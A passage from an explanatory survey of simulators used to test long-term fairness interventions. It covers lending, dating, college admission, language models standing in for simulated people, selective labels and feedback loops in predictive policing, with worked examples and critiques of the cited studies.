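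This label measures how long a borrower lasted, but the simulator uses it as the share of each instalment the borrower pays. In MAFE, a borrower defaults after falling more than 10 per cent short for at least two steps in a row. If the regression reproduces the label of 0.83 for a real borrower who lasted 30 months, the simulated borrower underpays from the start and almost certainly defaults after two months.

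The default rule also turns small differences in propensity into large differences in outcome. If the rule looks at each payment separately, someone with a propensity of 0.92 has a 4 per cent chance of missing the mark on both of the first two payments, while someone with a propensity of 0.88 has a 62 per cent chance. A regression that underestimates one group's propensity by four points could therefore create a large disparity in defaults that the real data do not contain.

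The formulas do not make clear how debt relief helps borrowers. One of the three decision-makers can reduce the instalment, but the borrower pays a share of whatever the bank requests, and the default rule depends on that share. Halving the instalment would also halve the payment, leaving the share unchanged. Relief would have to work by changing the attributes that determine the propensity, or through a step the paper does not describe.

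When a loan ends, a fixed rule adds 100 points to the borrower's credit score for repayment or subtracts 100 for default. Because the gain and the loss are equal, MAFE's bank can lend to riskier borrowers than the bank in Liu and colleagues' model before its loans start to lower a group's average score.

The rule similarly adjusts the number of months since the borrower last fell behind on a debt, adding five after repayment and subtracting five after default. A borrower with 40 months of clean history who defaults today would still have 35, when the correct number is zero. The published rule also sets no upper limit on the credit score, so someone who starts at 700 and repays two loans reaches 900, although the FICO scale ends at 850. Rejected applicants return to the pool unchanged and never stop applying.

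| Basis | Health environment | Loan environment |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Starting age, income, insurance and state of mind | Starting loan balance, interest rate, income and credit score |
| Regression | Health score | Qualification score, repayment propensity |
| Accounting | None | Balance, instalment |
| Assumption | Chances of illness, recovery and death; demand for insurance; effect of public spending; cost of new beds | Random variation in payments; default rule; changes when a loan ends; limit on payouts per step |

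### People who affect one another

In both environments, people affect one another mainly by competing for the same beds, subsidies or payouts. Illness does not spread from person to person, and a default has no direct effect on the borrower's family or neighbours. Such rules are easier to write and faster to run, but they leave out effects that people have on one another through friendship, imitation or prejudice.

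Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) put these influences at the centre of their simulator of online dating, described in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*. They used it to examine a disagreement about whether dating sites can weaken people's tendency to form relationships within their own race, a tendency that contributes to segregation and to income inequality between races. Hutson and colleagues had suggested that sites could do this, for instance by removing the option to search by race. Anderson and colleagues doubted that changes to a site would be enough, because people's preferences would persist.

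The simulated site opens with 300 users and gains four more each turn, which stands for roughly a day, for 2,000 turns. Every user belongs to one of two races and has four other yes-or-no traits. Users also have weights for how much each trait matters in a partner and beliefs about which traits tend to go together, which they use to guess what a profile leaves out. They search, send messages and start relationships, which move offline after seven rounds and count as long-term after 37. At each stage both people must want to continue. The chance that one of them does is

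1/(1 + e^−(m + t)),

where m is the expected quality of the match, from −1 to 1, and t is the time they have spent together in that phase. On first contact, the chance is 27 per cent for the worst possible match and 73 per cent for the best.

Users change one another's preferences through experience and norms. A good interaction with someone of the same race makes a user care more about dating within their race. The site's norm is the importance its users attach to race and other traits. It moves towards the average preference, and each user's preferences move towards it. Once a couple starts meeting offline, their preferences move towards the norms of the wider society instead.

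Removing the option to search by race raised the share of long-term relationships that were interracial from 10.5 to 18.3 per cent, but cut the total number of long-term relationships by almost 20 per cent. For every 100 relationships before the change, there were about 80 afterwards, and the number that were interracial rose from 10 or 11 to about 15. That is an increase of about two fifths, while the share rose by three quarters. The proportion of time users spent in offline relationships also fell, from 24 to 19 per cent. A company that makes money from satisfied users might be reluctant to make such a change.

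The site could also fix its norm so that race carried no weight. This raised the interracial share by 4 percentage points on its own and by less than 3 when users could no longer search by race. The effect was limited partly because couples who met offline absorbed society's norms again. Their standards kept shifting, so they took longer to find a suitable partner, and some left the site before they found one.

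Ionescu and colleagues took some settings from earlier research, such as couples meeting offline once a week on average. They varied five others, including the strength of racial bias in society, over 3,000 runs. Removing the race filter helped less when race was closely tied to other traits, because users could still search on those. Changing the site's norm helped most when norms strongly influenced preferences. In the model, Hutson and colleagues' proposals worked on average, but their effect depended on facts about society that a site cannot change.

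### A small advantage that lasts

Far simpler rules can also show what happens when people in a group help one another. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) simulates generations of people competing for college places. Two equal-sized groups start out identical, and each person is either a "high" or a "low" type. The college has places for a fraction α of the population and admits high types first, taking the same proportion of them from each group. If places remain, it fills them with low types in the same way. Each person admitted is a high type in the next generation with probability p. A high type who misses out stays high with a smaller probability q, and a low type who misses out stays low.

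Under these rules, any gap between the groups eventually disappears on average. With college places for 30 per cent of people and a 90 per cent chance of success, both groups end up with 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 per cent high types, even if one starts at 10 per cent and the other at 70. The gap can last longer when college leads to success more reliably, because as much as a fraction p of the expected gap can remain after each generation, where p is the chance of success. Halving the expected gap can take seven generations at p = 0.9 and 69 at p = 0.99.

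Chance also keeps creating new gaps between the groups, especially in small populations. When each group had about ten members, one group at some point held nearly all the high types, though this is less surprising because the college had only two places, enough for a tenth of the population. With 100 people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations was still about half the maximum that the college's capacity would allow.

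Pokharel and colleagues then add one rule. Members of the group with more high types who miss out on college get a small extra chance, ε, of being a high type. This "affinity advantage" stands for benefits such as contacts who help them find jobs. Either group can receive it, but once chance has put one group ahead, the rule tends to keep that group ahead. The paper's equations settle at about 35 per cent high types in the leading group and 20 per cent in the other when capacity and success rate are the same as before, q is zero and ε is only 3 percentage points.

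Above a certain threshold, the trailing group loses its places altogether. The threshold is

2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α),

or 15 percentage points in this example. To see why, suppose each group has 100 members, so that there are 60 places, and the leading group holds all of them. Of its 60 students, 54 become high types. The extra chance turns six of its other 40 members into high types as well, which makes 60, exactly enough to fill every place in the next generation.

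A more detailed simulation gave similar results. It replaced the two types with a continuous measure of ability and randomly varied both the benefit of college and the inheritance of ability. The two groups started with 500 people each and a standard deviation in ability of 1. When the leading group's unsuccessful applicants gained an average of 0.06 in ability, that group got about 60 per cent of college places in the end. With gains of 0.24 or more, its share often exceeded 70 per cent. Adding college places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

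This check supports the result less than it may seem to, because both versions assume that only the leading group's members receive extra help. In the detailed version, children also inherit their parent's full ability, apart from random variation. Real children of exceptional parents tend to be closer to the average, which would shrink a lead. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such forces, but they expect the same pattern whenever places are scarce, families pass on advantages, and a leading group gains from its lead. Whether a lead survives would still depend on whether the forces that sustain it are stronger than those that shrink it, and the model includes no data on that.

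### How much detail data can support

When a model has few rules, a reader can trace its results to their cause. In Pokharel and colleagues' simpler version, lasting separation comes from a single constant, and the paper gives the exact value at which one group loses every place. MAFE's health environment has 23 hand-set constants in its rules for illness, recovery, public health and hospital building. If an algorithm reduces deaths there, it is much harder to tell which constants the result depends on.

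Extra detail would still be worthwhile if data could determine the constants, but that can be difficult even for a very small model. Srikrishnan and Keller (2018) tested this in *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, using simulated households that may abandon their homes because of flooding. In the simpler of their two models, the decision depends only on how often a home flooded in the past ten years. The other model also considers the share of neighbouring homes that are empty, which raises the number of unknown constants from three to four. They generated artificial records with the four-constant model, so they knew the right answer, and then checked whether they could recover it from the records.

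With records of each home, 50 homes were enough to give strong evidence that neighbours mattered, but 25 were too few even after 50 years. With only the total number of empty homes each year, there was essentially no statistical evidence for the neighbour effect, even with 100 homes and 50 years of data. A change in one constant can offset a change in another. At the values Srikrishnan and Keller used, a household that has had two floods in ten years and has no empty homes nearby has a 12 per cent chance of leaving each year. A third flood raises this to 50 per cent, and so does having half the neighbouring homes empty. An annual total does not show which of the two made people leave. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020) notes more generally that many sets of values can reproduce the same output.

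Fairness simulators often have to rely on totals of this kind, such as a region's death rate or a group's default rate. Srikrishnan and Keller recommend starting with a simple model and adding rules only when the data support them. This guards against inventing detail, but their experiment shows the risk of following it too strictly. The simpler model wrongly attributed the neighbours' influence to flooding, so it predicted too many empty homes in later years. This error matters because long-run forecasts are the main reason for simulating fairness, yet a builder with only annual totals would have had no statistical grounds for adding the missing rule.

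When the data don't show whether people influence one another, a builder can run the simulator both with and without that influence. In Pokharel and colleagues' model, if there is no affinity advantage, a programme that brings the groups level once appears to be enough, at least in a large population. With the advantage, the next lead that one group gains by chance can grow into a lasting gap, so the programme would have to continue. A builder who ran only the version without the advantage would conclude that the programme could safely stop.

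## Using language models as the simulated people

A builder who doesn't know how people respond to a decision can use a language model instead of writing a behavioural rule. At each step, the program gives the model a person's profile, recent history and current situation. The model selects an action, and the program carries it out. In a lending simulator, the profile might describe a 34-year-old renter with two children and $9,000 of debt. If the bank refused her last month, the possible actions might be to apply again, try another lender or give up. Rejected applicants in MAFE's loan environment don't have this choice and never stop applying.

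The method appeals to modellers who have little behavioural data because the language model's training text already describes how people act in a wide range of situations. Modellers can also mention the influences on a decision in a prompt instead of writing a formula with a term for each one. They still need real data for the profiles and surroundings, and records of what people actually did to check the model's answers. Ordinary code usually still handles interest, balances and other accounting.

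Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, describe a general framework of this kind, the successor to SocioVerse. It computes each action as

b = f(p, e, m),

where p is the person's profile, e is what they can observe at that step, and m is their own recent actions, by default the last eight steps. The function f can be a language model or a written rule, so a researcher can swap one for the other and leave everything else alone. In ten textbook simulations, such as the spread of a rumour, three language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900 for consistency with the written rules. Repeated runs of the rules themselves scored 0.911. A language model can therefore stand in for a known rule, but in most fairness problems nobody knows the rule.

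### Segregation in Chicago

The framework's Chicago study tests whether simulated households would recreate the city's racial segregation. It measures segregation with the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to change neighbourhoods for both groups to be distributed the same way across the city. In the 2010 census, the index for Black and white residents across Chicago's 781 census tracts was 0.835.

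Zhang, Lin and colleagues compressed 2.65 million residents into 19,235 weighted households of 241 types, defined by race, income, family and neighbourhood. They started from the 2010 map, moved 15 per cent of the households at random, and ran the simulation for 15 steps to see whether the census pattern would return. At each step, they used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether a type of household was content in its tract and, if not, to compare other tracts. A full run took about 275,000 queries, even though one query covered all households of the same type in the same tract.

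| Groups compared | After random moves | After 15 steps | 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| Asian and white | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

On average over five runs, the language-model households closed 55 per cent of the Black–white gap and 71 per cent of the Hispanic–white gap. A much simpler rule had households move to the best available tract if fewer than half their neighbours shared their race. It did about as well on the Black–white gap, with the index reaching 0.788. Two more detailed rules reached or passed the census value but made Asian and white residents too segregated. The language model's advantage was that it came fairly close on all three indices at once.

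To find out what drove the result, the researchers tested a smaller area of 218 tracts with parts of the set-up removed. The Black–white index rose by 0.110 in the full version but fell by 0.033 when they left race out of the prompt. Without the limits on moving, segregation exceeded the census values. When they shuffled the tracts' other attributes, such as safety and school quality, about 60 per cent of the recovery remained.

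These tests also show how much the builders specified in advance. They used nine sociological studies to give each household type an ideal share of neighbours from its own group and weights for housing cost, schools and five other factors. Caps on moves helped stop the sorting near the real values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues write that differences in preference between groups arose "without any hand-coded preference rule", but the profiles already contained many of those preferences.

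They also report that the simulated racial shares account for 79 per cent of the variation in the real shares across tracts. It is hard to attribute that figure to the households' decisions, because 85 per cent of households started in the right place. If the other 15 per cent had been scattered evenly over the city, each tract would have started 15 per cent of the way from its census share to the city average. The simulated shares would then have accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation (1 − 0.15²) before anyone chose to move.

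### Half a billion household profiles

*S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger simulation project from the University of Hong Kong, tested its simulated choices against individual survey answers. The team built 500 million synthetic household profiles from real survey records, which they cleaned and translated into 36 common fields covering family, income, spending, assets, debt and attitudes. They drew each household's finances jointly, given its age, income and total spending, and ruled out incoherent combinations. They then adjusted the population to match selected totals, such as household size and home ownership. As with synthetic populations made from census totals, this can weaken links that the procedure doesn't use, such as one between education and debt.

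The choices come from YN-mini, a small language model that scores the available answers instead of writing text. Li and colleagues trained it on 2.9 million survey examples and tested it on 240,458 records from households and respondents outside the training data. It gave the recorded answer 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for a baseline that always gave the most common answer to each question. None of the 13 other models in the full test was more accurate than this baseline, although some were far larger than YN-mini.

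Accuracy favours the baseline, which never has to identify the people who give unusual answers. On a score that gives every possible answer to a question equal weight, YN-mini achieved 38.4 per cent and the baseline 32.2. Giving the model the right profile also improved its accuracy on a sample of 20,000 records to 74.4 per cent, compared with 71.2 with no profile and 69.6 with another respondent's. All these tests used the profiles of real respondents, so they don't show how well the model predicts the choices of the synthetic households, which have no recorded answers to compare with its predictions.

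When Li and colleagues simulated 12 million of those households, the results differed by age. Each household could put off a large purchase or borrow to make it, first with a goal and credit limit of 20,000 yuan and then with 30,000. The higher amounts raised average yearly consumption by 9,162 yuan among households whose decision-maker was aged 25 to 34. All 2,364,307 households with a decision-maker aged 65 or over put off the purchase both times. A researcher comparing credit policies by age would conclude that higher limits have no effect on older people, when the model might have produced that result. Li and colleagues advise checking this pattern against real behaviour before using it to forecast demand.

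The language of the prompt also affected the results. In a smaller experiment, raising the goal and limit by half increased consumption by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese, with the same model and the same finances.

Another test compared forecasts with the recorded spending of 1,060 real households. A larger model from the project had an average error 3.4 per cent below that of a benchmark in which every household plans its spending optimally. The improvement came entirely from the richest third of households, and the model did worse than the benchmark for both the poorest and middle thirds. Across all households, its average forecast was about 20 per cent too low. Li and colleagues have not established that the 1,060 households were absent from the data used to develop the models.

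### Right on average, wrong between groups

Simulated behaviour, like a starting population, can match the overall total and still get the gap between groups wrong. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people from each of two groups. In reality, 60 people from group A and 40 from group B apply again, and the bank approves half of each group's second applications, which gives 30 approvals for A and 20 for B. If 50 people from each group apply again in the simulation, the same approval rate gives the correct total of 50 approvals but no gap between the groups.

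| | Group A reapplies | Group B reapplies | Total | Difference in loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 60 | 40 | 100 | A gets 10 more |
| Simulator that erases the gap | 50 | 50 | 100 | None |
| Simulator that exaggerates it | 80 | 20 | 100 | A gets 30 more |
| Simulator that reverses it | 40 | 60 | 100 | B gets 10 more |
| Simulator that is too low for both | 45 | 25 | 70 | A gets 10 more |

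A check on the total would reject only the last simulator, which is the only one with the right gap.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared three language models with a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. On the survey's loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, young adults in France averaged 5.05 and people aged 65 or over averaged 4.06. Mistral Small 4, prompted with only the country, age group and year-end period, gave averages of 5.09 for young adults and 6.02 for the older group. This made older people the lonelier group, in line with a common stereotype. The model also reversed the gap in Italy and Poland, as did GPT-5.6 Terra.

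DeepSeek V4 Flash underestimated both French averages by about 0.7 points, so its estimate of the gap between them was nearly correct. Role-play contributed to the other two models' errors. When the researchers instead asked them to estimate the spread of scores in each age group directly, the error in the gap was smaller in every country.

### Misportrayed and flattened groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces such errors to how language models are trained. Online text seldom states its author's race or disability, and when a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. A model told to speak as a member of that group may therefore imitate what outsiders say about it. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which discourages the range of answers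 that real members would give.

They tested this with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023. For each identity, some participants answered as themselves, and others from outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then measured which set of answers the models' answers resembled more. For questions about what life is like for a member of the group, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When one model was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the border. The problem didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

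The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five answer categories. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of group members. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, turned the answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's.

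Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same problems if developers train them in the same way. However, their evidence is about opinions and written self-descriptions, and models could be better or worse at imitating people's decisions about loans or college.

Reduced variety among the simulated people can widen a disparity between groups even when every group's average is correct. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 60. Group A averages 60 and group B averages 50, and scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The college then admits 50 per cent of group A and 16 per cent of group B. If the simulated people have the right averages but a standard deviation of only 7, the college still admits half of group A but only 8 per cent of group B, because fewer people in group B score far enough above their group's average to reach 60.

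Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered their predictions for 22 survey questions before residents in and around Baltimore answered them, so the model could not have memorised the results. They built 1,271 simulated respondents, each from a real person's profile and 258 answers from the previous year. The predicted Black–white differences were in the right direction on 86 per cent of the questions tested. The predictions and the survey also gave a fairly similar order when the questions were ranked by how high Black residents scored relative to white residents, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match).

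But when Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the racial gap, ignoring its direction, the simulated and human rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.05). The simulated answers also had only about 60 per cent of the variance of the human answers. A simulator with these faults might correctly identify which group a lending policy favours, but it could not reliably distinguish a policy that cuts a disparity by a quarter from one that cuts it by half.

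### Better profiles and more training

One response is to give the model far more information about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. The researchers then simulated each person and compared the simulated answers with the person's real answers to questions they had held back.

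| Basis of the simulation | Accuracy on social survey questions |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, ignoring the person | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same material, with a model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile alone was barely better than ignoring the person. Richer profiles also restored some of the missing variety, raising the standard deviation of the answers from 70 per cent of the human value with demographic profiles to 87 per cent with interviews and surveys combined. In the college example, a standard deviation of 8.7 would raise group B's admission rate from 8 to 13 per cent, still below the true rate of 16 per cent.

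Combining interviews with surveys reduced the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 points, the same size as the gap in how consistently the people themselves answered. But interviews alone widened the accuracy gap between racial groups by 1.8 points.

Two other results matter more for a fairness simulator. Richer profiles did not improve predictions of what people did in games with real money, and no prompted simulation did better than predicting the average choice. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments. Across five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the human effect with demographic profiles and 4.9 times with the richest profiles. A fairness intervention is also a treatment, so a simulator that exaggerates treatment effects could make a weak policy look powerful.

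Fine-tuning, or training a model further on human answers, gave the best survey results but depended on detailed profiles. With demographic profiles alone, the fine-tuned model of Park and colleagues reached only 62.2 per cent. Fine-tuning can also work less well for some groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) fine-tuned a simulator on a small pilot survey, and one measure of agreement with human data, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for independents and 0.40 for conservatives. The figure for conservatives is very uncertain because there were only 215 of them.

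A conventional statistical method can do almost as well when such answers exist. In Park and colleagues' study, a set of decision trees trained on demographics and survey answers scored 72.6 per cent, while the language model scored 72.8 per cent without using anyone's answers to the questions it was predicting. The language model's main advantage is therefore on questions that nobody has yet asked.

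### Correcting the answers with a human sample

Another response accepts that the simulated answers are biased and measures the bias. The researcher asks a small sample of real people the same question and compares their answers with the model's predictions for them. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the corrected average as

λ × (average prediction for the population) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) in the human sample,

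where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose a model predicts that 50 per cent of refused applicants in group B will reapply. The researcher follows 100 of them, for whom the model predicted 52 per cent, and finds that 42 per cent do. With λ = 1, the corrected figure is 50 + 42 − 52 = 40 per cent.

Krsteski and colleagues tried this with 100 human answers on three survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. With demographic profiles and λ chosen to suit the data, the average error fell from 56 per cent of the true value to 4 per cent. Nearly all of this improvement came from the human answers, as adding the simulated ones improved precision only as much as four extra people would have, or seven with profiles based on past answers. Given a fixed number of human answers, they found it better to use most of them for correction than for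 fine-tuning.

A fairness study has to make the correction separately for each group. If it samples 100 people from each group and the true reapplication rates are 60 and 40 per cent, the estimate of the 20-point gap from the human samples alone would have a standard error of about 7 points. Even the largest gain in precision that Krsteski and colleagues found, equivalent to 14 extra people per hundred, would reduce this only to about 6.5 points.

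The correction also fixes only the average, not the individual answers behind it. That may be enough for a survey, but in a simulator, errors in individual answers carry over from one round to the next. A researcher could correct the first round by following applicants who are refused today, but could not correct a round set five years later in the same way, because nobody has lived for five years under a policy that no bank has adopted.

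### Few tests of fairness interventions

Few simulations appear to use language models in this way to test a fairness intervention. The Chicago study concerns a racial disparity but doesn't test a policy for reducing it. Most related work makes the language model the decision-maker. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gives four models matched profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage that differ only in whether the name suggests a particular race and gender. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) similarly audits simulated hiring decisions. These tests can show whether a model discriminates in its decisions, but not how applicants respond to rejection.

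MAFE does not simulate whether a refused borrower applies again, so that choice would be a natural first use for a language model. To check the model's answers, a builder would need to follow some refused borrowers from each group. But the builder could then write the observed reapplication rates into the simulator as a rule. The language model would be useful only if it could also predict how those rates would change under a new lending policy.

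## Simulating biased and missing records

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a police force records mainly the crimes that officers find or victims report. A simulator therefore needs rules for which events enter the records, called an observation process, as well as rules for what happens to people. Without an observation process, the simulated bank or police force works from complete records, which no real one has. An algorithm may then look fair only because it had information it would lack in practice.

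*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes two stages at which a crime can go unrecorded. Someone has to report it, and the police then have to record it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 crimes. In the first, victims report 60 per cent of crimes and the police record 90 per cent of those reports, so the records show 540 crimes. In the second, the rates are 40 and 75 per cent, so the records show 300. The paper merges the two stages into a single reporting rate because local police can almost never supply separate figures.

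Separating events from records also helps in judging a reform. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime policy in Bolivia and counts crimes and reports separately. The chance that a crime is reported depends partly on witness protection and trust in institutions. If greater trust raised reporting from 20 to 30 per cent while the number of crimes stayed at 1,000, police records would rise from 200 to 300. Anyone who saw only the records would wrongly conclude that crime had risen by half.

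### Outcomes the bank never sees

Researchers call an outcome a selective label if it becomes visible only after a particular decision, as repayment does after approval. The people whose outcomes are known are not a random sample, because the bank picked them. They can misrepresent their group, as in this example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
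| Approved | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and repay | 45 | 18 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 15 | 22 |

The bank's records show a repayment rate of 90 per cent in both groups, although 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B would repay. The bank violates equal opportunity because it approves 75 per cent of the people in group A who would repay (45 out of 60) but only 45 per cent in group B (18 out of 40). This gap does not appear in its records, because everyone known to have repaid was approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that checking equal opportunity only on approved people always gives a disparity of zero.

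The bank could instead predict what the refused applicants would have done, but errors in the predictions can also hide a disparity. Suppose a model is right about group A but predicts that only eight of the 80 people refused in group B would have repaid, when the true number is 22. The bank would then calculate that it approved 18 of the 26 people in group B who would repay, or 69 per cent. The gap in equal opportunity appears to be 6 percentage points instead of 30.

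Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals the average prediction error among refused applicants multiplied by the group's refusal rate. In group B, an average prediction error of 17.5 points and a refusal rate of 80 per cent lower the estimate by 14 points, from 40 to 26 per cent. The bank can reduce the error in the estimate by predicting repayment more accurately or by refusing fewer applicants from the group whose repayment it predicts badly.

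### Learning a fair policy without the missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues built SELLF, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy and a prediction model together. When training the prediction model, it gives extra weight to approved applicants of a kind that earlier policies usually refused. It penalises the policy when the estimated disparity exceeds half the permitted limit, which leaves the other half as a margin for prediction error. It adds another penalty when approved and refused applicants become too different. This second penalty encourages the bank to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse, and so learn their outcomes.

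They tested SELLF in three semi-synthetic environments, each of which compares two racial groups:

- **Credit:** Real credit scores supply the starting population, in ten bands. Scores change as in Liu and colleagues' model, except that repayment and default each move a borrower by one band. The measure of fairness is equal opportunity.
- **Recidivism:** The decision-maker grants bail or sends a defendant to jail, using American data on age and previous offences. A defendant who reoffends on bail moves into a higher band for previous offences. The measure is whether decisions are equally accurate for both groups.
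- **School admission:** A preparatory programme selects students for Brazil's national exam, ENEM, from a sample of 10,000 applicants in the state of São Paulo. Selection or an earlier pass raises a student's chance of passing, and growing older lowers it. The measure is the gap between the groups in the chance of passing.

The baselines were PPO, a standard method that maximizes only reward; POCAR and ELBERT, which are designed for long-term fairness; and FOCOPS, a general method for learning under constraints. None of them had access to the hidden outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a version of POCAR that was given the true disparity, which a simulator can calculate because it stores everyone's outcome. The target was a disparity of at most 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

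| Method | Disparity, credit | Disparity, recidivism | Disparity, school | Earnings, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 625 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 630 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 627 |
| POCAR, knowing the true disparity | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 246 |

In the credit environment, giving POCAR the true disparity reduced the disparity it produced from 0.37 to 0.05. Ordinary POCAR was unfair there because the disparity it measured was always zero, so its fairness penalty never applied. In the school environment, the same information lowered the disparity only from 0.14 to 0.12, mostly because the programme has little influence over the students' starting position and the rules of change. Researchers could not make this comparison with a real bank's records.

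In the recidivism environment, however, POCAR did worse with full knowledge of the disparity than without it, so the informed version's results are not an upper limit on performance. Where SELLF beat the informed version, the cause must be the algorithm, its settings or chance, because SELLF cannot have had better information. Chance is hard to rule out because Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm only once and then ran the result ten times. Fairness also lowered earnings in the credit environment, where SELLF earned about 60 per cent less than PPO.

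With other measures of fairness, SELLF sometimes had no advantage over the other methods. In the credit environment, every method ended with a disparity of 0.42 when the aim was to equalise the groups' ability to repay. When the aim was equally accurate decisions, SELLF's disparity was 0.07, while PPO's was 0.04 even though PPO doesn't optimise for fairness. In the recidivism environment, FOCOPS achieved perfect equal opportunity, but only because it jailed everyone.

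A real bank would also find SELLF hard to train. The theory behind it assumes that every kind of applicant the bank might refuse has had some chance of approval in the past, but real lenders always refuse some kinds. A variant that always refused the applicants it would otherwise have been least likely to approve still had a disparity of only 0.05 in the credit environment. But training took 500,000 simulated steps, and the simulated bank learned immediately whether each borrower repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest adapting the method to learn from historical records instead.

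### How patrols distort crime records

Unlike a bank, which knows which applicants it refused, the police have no list of the crimes they missed, and their own patrols affect which crimes they find. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simple model in which one officer covers two neighbourhoods. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by neighbourhood. Each day a program draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

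Suppose the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, but the records start with six crimes in A and four in B. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Officer visits | Crime found? | Balls for A | Balls for B | Chance of visiting A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 2 | A | No | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 3 | B | Yes | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| 4 | A | Yes | 8 | 5 | 62% |

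More patrolling does not correct the initial error. The first new ball belongs to A with probability 0.6, so A's expected share after it is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, which is still 60 per cent. Later balls also leave the expected share unchanged. In any single run, A's share eventually settles at a random level, typically within about 15 points of 60 per cent.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually goes only to the neighbourhood with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and 11 per cent in the other. Their proof describes what happens if the process runs forever, and with rates this close, the shift is slow. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and follows its average path, the higher-crime neighbourhood gets 60 per cent of the visits only after more than 180 years of daily patrols.

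Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. They gave each ball, which represents a record, a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 days, the model was sending practically all patrols to the first area, although only 56.7 per cent of the incidents occurred there.

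They correct this by discarding more of the records from the area that gets more patrols. At the start of the example, the officer visits A 60 per cent of the time, so the program would keep only 40 per cent of the crimes found there. It would keep 60 per cent of those found in B, which gets 40 per cent of the visits. In each area, the share of visits multiplied by the share of records kept is 24 per cent, so equal crime rates now add equal numbers of balls on average. In simulations, this correction brought the proportions of balls in the urn close to those of the true crime rates. It did the same, with more fluctuation, for the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime prediction software to police forces.

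Crimes reported by residents also limit the feedback loop, because reports come in no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, about 60 per cent of patrols go to the first Oakland area under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, close to the correct 56.7 per cent. But this assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their remedy may fail if residents don't.

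### Drug records in Oakland

The drug-use estimates in that simulation came from Lum and Isaac (2016), who tested PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's police records in *To predict and serve?*. To estimate how much drug crime the police had missed, they combined a synthetic population of the city with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks Americans about their own drug use. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across Oakland, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

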